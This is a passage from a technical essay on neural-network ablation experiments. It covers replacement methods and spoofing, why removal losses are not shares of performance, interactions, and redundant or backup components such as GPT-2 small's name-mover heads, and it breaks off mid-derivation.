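# Proportional loss and self-sufficiency in neural network ablation: what removal experiments can and cannot show

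## What an ablation experiment measures

In an ablation experiment, researchers disable part of a trained neural network and measure how the network's performance on a task changes. They use the change to infer what the disabled part does. The method comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, silenced the twenty units of its first hidden layer one at a time, and recorded how far accuracy fell from the original 94.6 per cent. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when they silenced unit 12 and by 1.4 points when they silenced unit 6.

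Researchers now run most ablation experiments on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and the experiments are hard to follow without knowing roughly how a transformer is built.

### Components and the residual stream

A neuron, the smallest working part of a neural network, takes a weighted sum of some numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and outputs the result. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of often thousands of neurons that transforms each token's vector separately. Here, "component" means any part of a network that an experimenter can remove separately: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in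 activation space, which is the space of intermediate numbers the network computes.

These parts do not form a simple chain in which each one feeds only the next. Every layer adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. By the last layer the stream holds

$$\text{starting vector} + \sum_{k} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right)$$

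where k runs over the layers and the starting vector encodes the token itself. Elhage and colleagues also showed that the heads within one layer work in parallel and that each adds its own vector to the stream, so the sum breaks down further, to single heads. Every later component takes its input from this stream. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect the answer through the vector it leaves in the sum, and also by changing what layers 4 and up compute.

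At the end, the network converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is "John". The logit margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here "John" minus "Mary". Researchers like this margin because it adds up the way the stream does. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the components' part of a logit as an exact sum of one signed number per component. Each number is the component's activation multiplied by how far its output points towards the token.

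Those numbers can't simply be read as shares of the work, for two reasons. First, a normalisation step rescales the final stream by a factor that depends on the whole sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves this step out of its notation because, for one fixed input, it amounts to little more than a common rescaling. Second, and harder to set aside, the sum takes every activation as given from one run of the network. An ablation is a different run, in which all the later activations may change.

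### Scores, removal losses and keep-only tests

Let N be the set of all components, and let v(S) be the network's score on a task when only the components in the set S are intact. The score might be the average logit margin over a few hundred prompts, or accuracy, or something else that rises with performance. The intact network scores v(N). The removal loss of a component A is the fall in score when A alone goes:

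$$\text{removal loss of } A = v(N) - v(N \text{ without } A)$$

In a keep-only test, the experimenter disables everything except a chosen set S and measures the remaining performance, v(S).

Barez and colleagues recommend both tests in normalised form. Their "necessity score" is the removal loss divided by v(N), and their "sufficiency score" is v(S) divided by v(N). Neither ratio subtracts the network's score with everything disabled. On a two-choice task scored by accuracy, for example, guessing earns 50 per cent, so a kept set that contributes nothing can still have a sufficiency score of one half.

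A component's removal loss also depends on the task. When Meyes and colleagues silenced unit 3 of their digit-recognition network, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points, so the unit's removal loss for recognising fives is negative.

### What to put in place of the missing part

Ablating a component means running the trained network with that component's output replaced by a value that carries no information about the current input. In a transformer, "disabled" does not have a completely clear meaning, because later layers still need a value from every component, and the experimenter has to choose one of the many that would qualify.

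Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, so the component adds nothing to the stream. Nothing in training makes zero a neutral state, so it is "an arbitrary value to the model", as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example that it credits to the researcher Neel Nanda. Suppose a head adds the value 100 to the stream on every input. Its output carries no information, but the later layers have adapted to the extra 100, so zeroing the head may wreck the network's performance.

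Mean ablation deals with that case by replacing the component's output with its average over some set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a fixed average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study still used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it could feasibly run barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

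Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. Mean and resample ablation both keep the network closer to states it normally occupies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If every prompt in the set ends where a name should follow, a component that signals "a name comes next" still signals this after its "removal", and the experiment will show no loss for that part of its work. Preserving constant information is useful for isolating a narrow task, provided the reader knows which set of inputs the experimenter used.

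### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that replacing a component's output can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the later layers respond as they would to a different input, or puts them in a state that no training input produced.

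The sentence about Mary and John shows how this inflates a measured loss. Suppose some head marks which name has already occurred twice, and the intact margin in favour of "John" is 3. If the later layers lacked the mark, the margin might be 0. Now resample the head from a prompt in which John is the repeated name. The later layers receive a mark on the wrong person, and the margin could fall to −3. The measured removal loss would then be 6, and the missing information would account for 3 of it. If the replacement came from a prompt about two other people, the mark would be on somebody who does not appear in the text, and its effect would be hard to predict.

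Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, measures the best performance the network could have achieved without the component. It replaces the component with the single constant value that does the least damage on average over the task, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other uninformative replacement can do less damage on average. Let g(a) be the average damage when the constant a replaces the component on every input. Zero ablation and mean ablation each fix one value of a, so neither can do less damage than the minimum of g. Resampling picks a at random without regard to the current input, so its expected damage is an average of values of g, which also cannot be below the minimum. All these methods withhold the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage above the minimum to spoofing.

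The excess made up most of the measured damage. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured damage as the divergence of the ablated network's predictions from the intact network's. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. The ranking of components also changed with the method. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful procedure that takes the replacement from a copy of the same sentence with the names changed. This procedure is available only for tasks like this one. The rank correlation with it was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

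These figures come from one small model and one task. Optimal ablation also uses a constant fitted to the task, so the constant itself may help the model perform it. Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain, because every value a component can take might convey something to the later layers. It seems safest to read their number as the least that removing a component can reduce performance when the replacement is a constant or a random draw that ignores the input.

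Keep-only tests are more sensitive to the choice of replacement values because they replace nearly the whole network at once. Oskin ran both tests on a model of GPT-2 small's size, using the components that his method identified as responsible for each prediction. Removing those components changed the prediction in 81, 74 and 75 per cent of cases under zero, mean and resample ablation respectively. Keeping only those components preserved it in 33, 5 and 3 per cent, so the keep-only success rate with zeros was about ten times the rate with resampling.

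Oskin's explanation is that most of what this model adds to the stream at a given position lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything outside the kept set removes that opposition too, so the correct token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The preprint has a single author and gives this comparison for only one of the models it studies. Zeroing can also make the kept part look worse. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, with zeros in place of the discarded components, the kept part had to be larger to perform well. Its explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push the later layers into unfamiliar states. The direction of the error therefore can't be assumed in advance. *Criterion I1 — Necessity*, an online checklist for this kind of research, asks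 for a removal result to hold under at least two ablation methods, which is easy to do and catches some of these errors.

### Two components, three arrangements

Suppose the replacement value is appropriate and every score is exact. A network with two components, A and B, scores 10 when both are intact and 0 when both are removed. These two scores don't determine how the score depends on each component. The table gives three possibilities.

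| Arrangement | Both intact | Only A intact | Only B intact | Both gone | Removal loss of A | Removal loss of B | Sum of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B add | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

When the components' effects add, each supplies its own points whether or not the other is there. Two heads might do this if each pushed the margin towards "John" and nothing later reacted to either. When either component suffices, the remaining one brings the score to 10 by itself, so removing just one doesn't lower the score. When both are needed, perhaps because B works on a signal that only A produces, removing either one lowers the score by all 10 points.

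Removing both components costs 10 points in every row. The separate removal losses sum to 10, to 0 and to 20.

When a network has only two components, A and B, keeping only A is the same as removing B. A's keep-only score is therefore always 10 minus B's removal loss. How that score relates to A's own removal loss depends on how the components are arranged. In the row where A alone scores a perfect 10, A's removal loss is 0.

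### Two inferences

Researchers commonly draw two conclusions from experiments like these. The first is that the size of the loss after removing a component shows how much the component contributes. A researcher might write, "Ablating this head removes 60 per cent of the logit margin, so the head does 60 per cent of the work." Researchers also often infer from a small loss that a component is unimportant. Meyes and colleagues write that unit 6, whose removal caused a loss of 1.4 points, "seems to play only a minor role in the classification task". Claims that loss is proportional to contribution may concern a component's share of the total, the effect of partly weakening it, or the number of components removed.

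The other conclusion infers independence from a keep-only test: "With every other head ablated, these heads still solve the task, so they are self-sufficient." Barez and colleagues include a version of this inference in their definition of the sufficiency score, where a high value indicates that the set "alone implements much of the behaviour". The meaning of "alone" depends on what the experimenter left running and what the replacement values supplied.

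## Does the loss equal the component's share?

The statement that loss is proportional to contribution can mean any of three things. The share claim is that the loss from removing a component equals its part of the total performance, so a head whose removal lowers a score from 10 to 4 supplies 6 of the 10 points. The dose claim is that weakening a component causes a proportional fraction of its full removal loss, so halving its signal causes half the loss. The amount claim is that when components are removed one after another, the loss grows in proportion to the number removed.

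None of these claims implies another, as an example with two components shows. Let a and b be the strengths of components A and B, from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). Each score in the table is 10 when both components are intact and 0 when both are removed, and satisfies exactly one of the claims.

| Score | Share claim | Dose claim | Amount claim, removing A and then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6a² + 4b² | true: the losses are 6 and 4 | false: halving A costs 4.5, not 3 | false: 10, 4, 0 |
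| 10ab | false: the losses are 10 and 10 | true: halving either costs 5 | false: 10, 0, 0 |
| 10a² + 5b² − 5a²b² | false: the losses are 5 and 0 | false: halving A costs 3.75, not 2.5 | true: 10, 5, 0 |

The one exception would be if the loss were proportional to the number of components removed for every possible selection. All components would then have equal shares, and the share claim would follow. A curve drawn for one order of removal, or averaged over random orders, is much weaker evidence.

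### The argument by premises

The reasoning behind a statement like "this head does 60 per cent of the work" goes roughly as follows.

1. The experiment measured the component's removal loss correctly.
2. The components combine by adding: each supplies the same number of points whatever else is intact.
3. So the removal loss is the component's share of the total.

The conclusion does follow. If the components add, there is a fixed number w for each component i such that

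$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

where v(∅) is the score with everything disabled. Removing component i then costs exactly its own w, and its share is that number divided by v(N) − v(∅). Any trouble has to come from the premises.

Premise 1 covers how the total is measured as well as the choice of replacement value. A share is a ratio, so the experimenter has to measure the total in the same way as the part. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They report that one or two neurons in each model carry between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the total effect. They replaced the neurons' values with those from a partner statement with the opposite answer, then divided the fall in the logit margin by the intact margin. In Llama-3-8B, the margin summed over the two statements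 of a pair fell from 7.78 to 3.67.

Swapping every component in the same way would have turned the model's output into its output on the partner statement and reversed the margin to −7.78. The same formula would then give the whole network a share of 200 per cent. Measured against the loss from a full swap, the neurons' share is about 26 to 28 per cent. The preprint also contains good evidence that later components respond almost linearly as the neurons' signal weakens, but this describes the effect of weakening the signal by different amounts and does not settle what the neurons' share is.

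Whether Premise 2 holds depends on the score as well as the network. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit margin between two possible answers, and nothing else contributes. Removing either head lowers the margin by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the losses add. If the score is instead the probability of the right answer, it is 98.2 per cent with both heads, 88.1 per cent with one and 50 per cent with neither. Removing either head alone now lowers the score by about 10 points, and removing both lowers it by 48. Reading the separate losses as shares would leave most of the total unaccounted for, even though the heads are the same.

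### Interactions

Joint removals provide an exact test of premise 2. Write L(M) for the loss from removing the whole set M at once, that is, v(N) minus v(N without M). The interaction of two components is the part of their joint loss that the separate losses don't account for:

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

In the two-component examples from the previous section, the interaction is +10 when either component suffices, since removing each alone costs nothing. When both are needed it is 10 − 20 = −10. For three components, subtract the single losses and the pair interactions from the joint loss, and the remainder is the interaction of all three. The same recipe works for sets of any size, so a joint loss always splits into single losses and interactions:

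$$L(M) = \sum_{i \in M} L(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq M \\ |T| \ge 2}} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, L(R)$$

The expression for I(T) is a Möbius formula, an identity that requires no assumptions about the network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) applies it to the logits, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) derives the same split for a score such as the logit margin.

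If every interaction is zero, each joint loss is the sum of its components' single losses, and the losses are shares in every subset. Conversely, if each joint loss is such a sum, all pair interactions are zero by definition. The interaction of any three components is then their joint loss minus their single losses, which is also zero, and the same reasoning extends to sets of any size. Premise 2 is therefore equivalent to all interactions being zero. A network with n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions, so GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, has about 2 × 10⁴³ among its heads alone.

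Nonlinear functions inside the network can cause interactions, but a purely linear network can have them too. Suppose A writes one unit of useful signal into the residual stream, and B reads that unit and writes a second copy, so the score is 2. Removing B lowers the score by 1. Removing A lowers it by 2, because B then has nothing to copy, and removing both also lowers it by 2. The separate losses sum to 3, more than the joint loss, because both include the copied unit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions of the same sign in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They paired heads that help the model avoid the repeated name with the earlier heads that supply them with information. All 36 pairs had negative interactions, the largest −0.503 on the logit margin.

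### Equal losses in three different systems

The separate losses can sum to the loss from removing everything even when components interact, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out. Checking that sum is therefore not a substitute for joint removals, although it is simpler.

A system of three interchangeable components might score 9 with all three, 6 with any two, and 0 with none. These scores don't determine what one component scores alone, and the table gives three possibilities. In the additive system, a lone component scores 3. In the quorum system it scores 0, because the task needs at least two. In the spare system it scores 6, so a second component adds nothing and a third adds 3.

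| | Additive | Quorum | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with all three intact | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Score with two intact | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Score with one intact | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Loss from removing any one | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the three single losses | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Loss from removing any two | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Interaction of each pair | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Interaction of all three | 0 | −9 | +9 |

Removing any one component causes a loss of 3, a third of the total, and the three losses sum to 9 in every column. A researcher who removed each component alone, and then all of them together, would record the same numbers for all three systems, so no statistical analysis of those numbers could tell the systems apart, however many prompts the researcher ran. In the quorum system, the three pair interactions contribute +9 and the interaction of all three components contributes −9, so they cancel. In the spare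 system, they cancel with the signs reversed.

The difference matters when someone uses the shares to make predictions. A reader told that each component does a third of the work would expect a second removal to lower the score from 6 to 3, just as the first lowered it from 9 to 6. That is right for the additive system, but the quorum system drops to 0 and the spare system stays at 6.

If the separate losses do not sum to the total, at least one interaction is nonzero, which counts against additivity, but losses that do sum to the total are not evidence of additivity.

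### Interactions in trained networks

In practice, the losses from removing parts separately often add up to a total that differs greatly from the loss from removing them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 that earlier research had identified as the circuit for the Mary-and-John task and the other 118. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its output on a prompt in which no name repeats, and they averaged the results over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Removing the circuit lowered the logit margin by 4.75 and removing the other heads lowered it by 1.44, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The first two losses are 129 and 39 per cent of the third.

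The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. With the circuit intact, removing the other heads lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, those heads favour the wrong name, and removing them raises the margin by 1.08. It is hard to assign a fixed share of the margin to a group whose effect changes sign. The pattern isn't an artefact of averaging, since removing every head lowered the margin less than removing the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

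Removing components together can also cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. When Gong and colleagues removed eleven heads of the same model that write names to the output, the loss was 1.9 times the sum of the eleven separate losses. By contrast, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports cases where the sum was larger. It split groups of heads in several language models into the five that respond most strongly to repeated text and the rest. In four of the models, the separate losses of the two parts added up to well over the loss from removing the whole group.

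Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic comparison in *Accordion*. Their language model runs each layer from 7 to 18 twice in a row with the same weights. They disabled only the second runs, one at a time and in groups of three, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token in 1,800 documents. They report the difference in millinats per token. A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, the natural-logarithm unit researchers usually use for prediction loss.

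For layers 7, 8 and 9, the losses from removing each layer alone summed to 24.65, while removing all three together caused a loss of 8.07. Across the four groups of adjacent layers, the loss from joint removal was between 15 and 33 per cent of the sum. For groups spaced four layers apart, such as 7, 11 and 15, it was between 96 and 103 per cent.

Within each of the four spaced groups, the single losses add up almost exactly to the joint loss. Together the groups cover all twelve layers, and their joint losses total 53.62, about four times the loss of 13.38 from disabling all twelve second runs at once. So losses that add within each tested set may not add across the sets combined. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the single losses are not independent contributions, and they leave the mechanism open.

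### Two removals that each erase everything

Shares can also add up to more than the whole simply because either of two removals is enough to destroy performance. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tests two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with mechanisms that need less computation to process a sequence. Of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, six use ordinary ("full") attention and 18 use linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each running attention side by side with a state-space mechanism, which also needs less computation than ordinary attention. The researchers removed all instances of one type at a time and measured accuracy on five benchmarks.

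| Model and condition | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, intact | .489 | .742 | .516 | .350 | .285 |
| Qwen, no linear-attention layers | .250 | .261 | .268 | .000 | .230 |
| Qwen, no full-attention layers | .214 | .227 | .341 | .000 | .267 |
| Falcon, intact | .568 | .736 | .512 | .400 | .223 |
| Falcon, no state-space paths | .224 | .211 | .265 | .030 | .263 |
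| Falcon, no attention paths | .228 | .214 | .369 | .000 | .227 |

MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing scores about .25. The intact Qwen model scores .239 above that. Removing the linear-attention layers lowers the score by .239, and removing the full-attention layers lowers it by about .275, so either removal alone eliminates the model's whole margin above chance. If each loss equalled the component's share of that margin, the shares would be 100 and about 115 per cent.

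Someone who forgot to subtract the guessing level would get 49 and 56 per cent. These figures add up to about 100 only because of where the guessing level happens to be, but they could easily be mistaken for a division of labour between two mechanisms, with a little measurement error.

The other benchmarks mostly show the same pattern. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems that are hard to guess, each removal again eliminates all of Qwen's performance. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses among four continuations of a passage, the removals eliminate 93 and 66 per cent of the above-chance score, which still adds up to far more than 100 per cent. TruthfulQA is uninformative because both intact models score low on it, which leaves little room for a drop, and Falcon's score rises slightly after removal.

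If the contributions of the two layer types added up, removing each type separately could not eliminate all of the network's above-chance performance both times. Borobia and colleagues' controls make it doubtful that this happened in Qwen because both types are necessary, as in the two-component arrangement where removing either component loses all 10 points. When they removed six random layers, average accuracy over the five benchmarks was .206, compared with .210 when they removed the six full-attention layers. With 18 layers, the figures were .199 for random removal and .202 for targeted removal. The type of layer removed therefore made practically no difference to accuracy.

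The Qwen intervention also removes more than linear attention. To disable a layer, the researchers passed its input straight through as its output, which removes the layer's feed-forward part too. The "No linear attention" condition therefore removes three quarters of the network. Falcon gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers zeroed one path and left the other path and the feed-forward part running. Its two MMLU losses are still 108 and 107 per cent of its above-chance score.

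Accuracy can't fall much below guessing, so it hides differences between removals that both reach that floor. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, can still show them. Qwen's perplexity rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the linear-attention layers and to 625 without the full-attention layers, even though removing the linear-attention layers did slightly less damage on MMLU. Borobia and colleagues also compared the 625 with a mean of 41,154 after removing six random layers. This comparison makes the full-attention layers look unusually dispensable, but the mean comes from five trials, and one trial that removed the first layer reached 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, which is less than 625. The researchers advise caution about this control.

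The main conclusion, that both mechanisms matter to performance, doesn't depend on shares. The experiments don't support the claim that linear attention contributes some percentage of performance and full attention the rest, because two losses of about 100 per cent can't be shares of a single total. Both models have under a billion parameters, and the GSM8K scores come from only 100 problems, but neither limitation could explain losses that add up to about 200 per cent.

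### Shares as an approximation

Few useful models of complicated systems are exact. If the interactions between components are small, or cancel in the cases that matter, attributing 60 per cent of a model's performance to one head might still be accurate enough.

That position is reasonable, and researchers can test it. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) gave each component of a network a fixed score and predicted the effect of removing a set of components by adding their scores. They then tested the predictions by removing sets they had not used to find the scores. One of their networks was an image classifier with 22,720 components. When they removed a random 5 per cent of these, predictions based on the losses from removing each component alone had a correlation of 0.34 with the measured results, the best of the four existing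 methods they tried.

Their own method did considerably better. Instead of removing components singly, they removed about 100,000 random sets for each image and fitted the additive scores that best matched the outcomes. These scores reached a correlation of 0.65. So an additive description of a network with many interactions can have real predictive value. The scores that make it work, though, are not the removal losses. A fitted score describes what a component contributes when a random 5 per cent of the network is missing, and a removal loss describes what it contributes when everything else is there. (Shapley values, another way of assigning shares, average over many more such conditions.)

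A correlation is also too lenient a test for a share. It would still be perfect if every predicted loss were four times too large, which is the size of the error Zhang and colleagues found when they added up single losses across all twelve layers. Supporting a claim about percentages requires reporting the error in points, next to the differences between the shares being compared. It also requires joint removals of the sizes the claim covers. Shares of the total concern everything from one component to all of them, and good predictions at 5 per cent don't show that predictions will be good at 50. In a smaller image classifier, Shah and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.74 when they removed 10 per cent of the components and 0.68 when they removed 15 per cent.

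The approximation sometimes fails for single components but works for larger units. In the *Accordion* measurements, the four blocks of adjacent layers have joint losses of 8.07, 3.61, 1.23 and 0.25. These sum to 13.16, very close to the 13.38 from disabling all twelve second runs. Layers 7 to 9 may well account for 60 per cent of the benefit of running layers twice, and the remaining blocks for 27, 9 and 2 per cent. The evidence for this is far stronger than for any claim about layer 7 alone, but the matching total doesn't prove it, because the quorum and spare systems also produce one. Four blocks have eleven interactions, and the total constrains only their sum. Removing the blocks in pairs and in threes, which takes ten more conditions, would show whether each interaction is small.

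## Redundancy and hidden backups

Under the share claim, two components each have a share of zero if either one is enough on its own. This happens because of redundancy, which means that other components can supply what the removed one supplied. Two components may do the same job at the same time, one may take over only when the other fails, or many units may hold overlapping information. Removing components one at a time misses something different in each case.

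### Duplicates, backups and overlap

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment and shatter it. The bottle would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown. Philosophers call this overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is sufficient for the effect. Someone who asks only what would have happened without one particular throw will not identify either throw as a cause.

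Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first. It shatters the bottle, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle stood. This is an example of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and so prevents another sufficient cause from producing it. A backup component in a neural network is like Billy's rock. It matters little while the network is intact, but much more once another component is removed.

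Mueller's example of overdetermination in a network has two neurons, each of which can drive a third close to its maximum. Suppose the third neuron's output is a logistic function of its input. The input is −4 when both neurons are silent, and each active neuron adds 8. The output is then 0.018 with neither neuron active, 0.982 with one and 0.99999 with both. Removing either neuron alone lowers the output by less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.98. A researcher who ablated them separately would probably dismiss both as unimportant.

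In a case of preemption, Mueller expects simple ablation to find the first component and miss the backup. This is right if the backup is imperfect, because removing the first component then causes some loss. If the backup is perfect, removing the first component causes no loss, just as the bottle would have shattered without Suzy, so ablation misses both. The removal scores are then the same as for two duplicates and can't by themselves distinguish preemption from overdetermination. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure what the suspected backup contributes in the intact network, while the other component is working.

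With preemption and an imperfect backup, the researcher can remove the component already found and test all the others again. With overdetermination, the first round finds nothing, so the researcher has to remove sets of components without knowing where to begin. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests adding the reverse experiment, in which the researcher takes an input that leaves a component inactive, injects a high activation, and checks whether the behaviour appears. This would find each of the two neurons above, since the other one would be inactive. It requires an injected value that the later layers can handle normally.

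It isn't clear how often exact overdetermination occurs. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that components pushing in the same direction usually each contribute a measurable amount. Whether two components look like duplicates depends on the inputs. In one of Mueller's examples, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms both help predict the names of countries, so they might be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions.

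Overlap can also be spread over many neurons without any of them duplicating another. Suppose three neurons carry the values x, y and x + y, so that any one value can be calculated from the other two. If the later layers can do that calculation, removing any single neuron causes no loss, and a researcher looking for its duplicate won't find one. If they can't, removing the neuron that carries x causes a loss even though the layer still contains all the information about x. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that x was available nowhere else.

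### Relevance and replaceability

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of overlap in image-recognition networks. Each layer of these networks produces many channels, each a map of where a pattern occurs in the image. A channel's relevance is how much its activity is related to the task, and its replaceability is how well the other channels in the same layer can supply its function. Removing a highly relevant channel may do less damage than removing a less relevant one, because the remaining channels may carry the same information as the first but not the second.

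Safaai and colleagues measured each channel's relevance by correlating its average activity with the network's logit margin, and its overlap by correlating it with every other channel in its layer. They converted each correlation ρ into an amount of information, −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is zero when ρ is 0 and grows as ρ approaches 1 or −1.

In three architectures trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, the overlap measure had a correlation of only about 0.05 with a score that tracks relevance almost perfectly. Another local measure, how strongly a channel captures variation in its input, had an average rank correlation of 0.012 with relevance. This second correlation was strong before training (0.71 in ResNet-18, one of the three architectures), so training largely removes it.

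Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining the networks. When a removal did more than trivial damage, they reconstructed the missing channel from eight of its peers and inserted the reconstruction. This helped in 84.3 per cent of cases and reversed a median of 68.7 per cent of the damage. In shallow layers, a single near-duplicate often held most of the recoverable information about a channel, while in deeper layers this information was more often spread across several peers.

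The researchers did the reconstruction themselves. Their result shows that most of what the channel supplied was still present in the layer, but the damaged networks had not fully used it, or there would have been no damage to recover. Overlapping information is therefore weaker evidence than a working backup. The predictive effects were also modest. Among channels of similar relevance, the damage recovered had a correlation of 0.218 with the quality of the peer reconstruction and −0.004 with relevance itself.

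The distinction helps predict which channels a network can do without. Safaai and colleagues removed many channels and briefly retrained the networks. In all three architectures, the networks retained more accuracy when the channels were chosen by the best method based on local measures than by the best method based on relevance, with a difference of 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points on the study's summary measure. In one architecture, however, removing the channels with the smallest weights worked better than either method. Most of this evidence comes from small images, and the measurements cover only replacement within a layer, so they would not detect a backup in a later layer.

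### The name movers of GPT-2 small

Researchers first described backup heads in detail in the network that performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of them, with an average logit margin of 3.56.

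The paper traces the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads that works in roughly three steps. Early heads detect that "Mary" has occurred twice. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a final group of heads, the name movers, attend less to "Mary". The name movers attend to the remaining name instead and copy it to the output.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output along its direct path to the logits with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The other heads still received the original signal, so they couldn't react to the change. This identified three heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and position. A separate test supported the interpretation that these heads copy names. When the researchers passed a name through these heads' weights, the same name was among the five highest-scoring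 tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, using mean ablation. They expected a large loss, but the margin fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the direct-path experiment in the damaged network, they found that other heads were now writing the right name to the output. They chose a cutoff of eight and called the eight heads with the largest direct effect backup name movers.

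These eight heads were already active in the intact network, though not all in the same way. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would select for perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely when researchers examine only a narrow part of what a network learned to do, and the variety among the eight heads fits this explanation. They also suggest that the compensation might come from dropout, which randomly silences parts of the network during training, but they didn't test this.

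A keep-only test would not have revealed that the backups were missing. When the researchers kept a simpler circuit without the backups and disabled all the other heads, its margin differed from the whole network's by 0.1. The margin of the full 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a requirement, which they call completeness. Let C be the proposed circuit and K any set of heads in it. Then

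$$\left|\,v(C \text{ without } K) - v(N \text{ without } K)\,\right|$$

should be small for every choice of K. A circuit that lists the name movers but not their backups fails when K is the set of name movers, because the circuit then has nothing to copy the name while the whole network still has the backups.

The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, 87 per cent of the original margin. Even with eight backups listed, the circuit doesn't account for everything the network can do when parts of it are missing.

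### A backup with no trace in the intact network

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking again after a removal. Gong and colleagues prove that in some cases this second look is unavoidable. Their construction contains a primary component, a backup and an irrelevant component. Let q be 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is gone. Let b and n be the activations of the backup and the irrelevant component, both equal to 1 in the intact network and 0 when removed. With a maximum score of 10, the construction amounts to

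$$\text{score} = 10\,\bigl[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\bigr]$$

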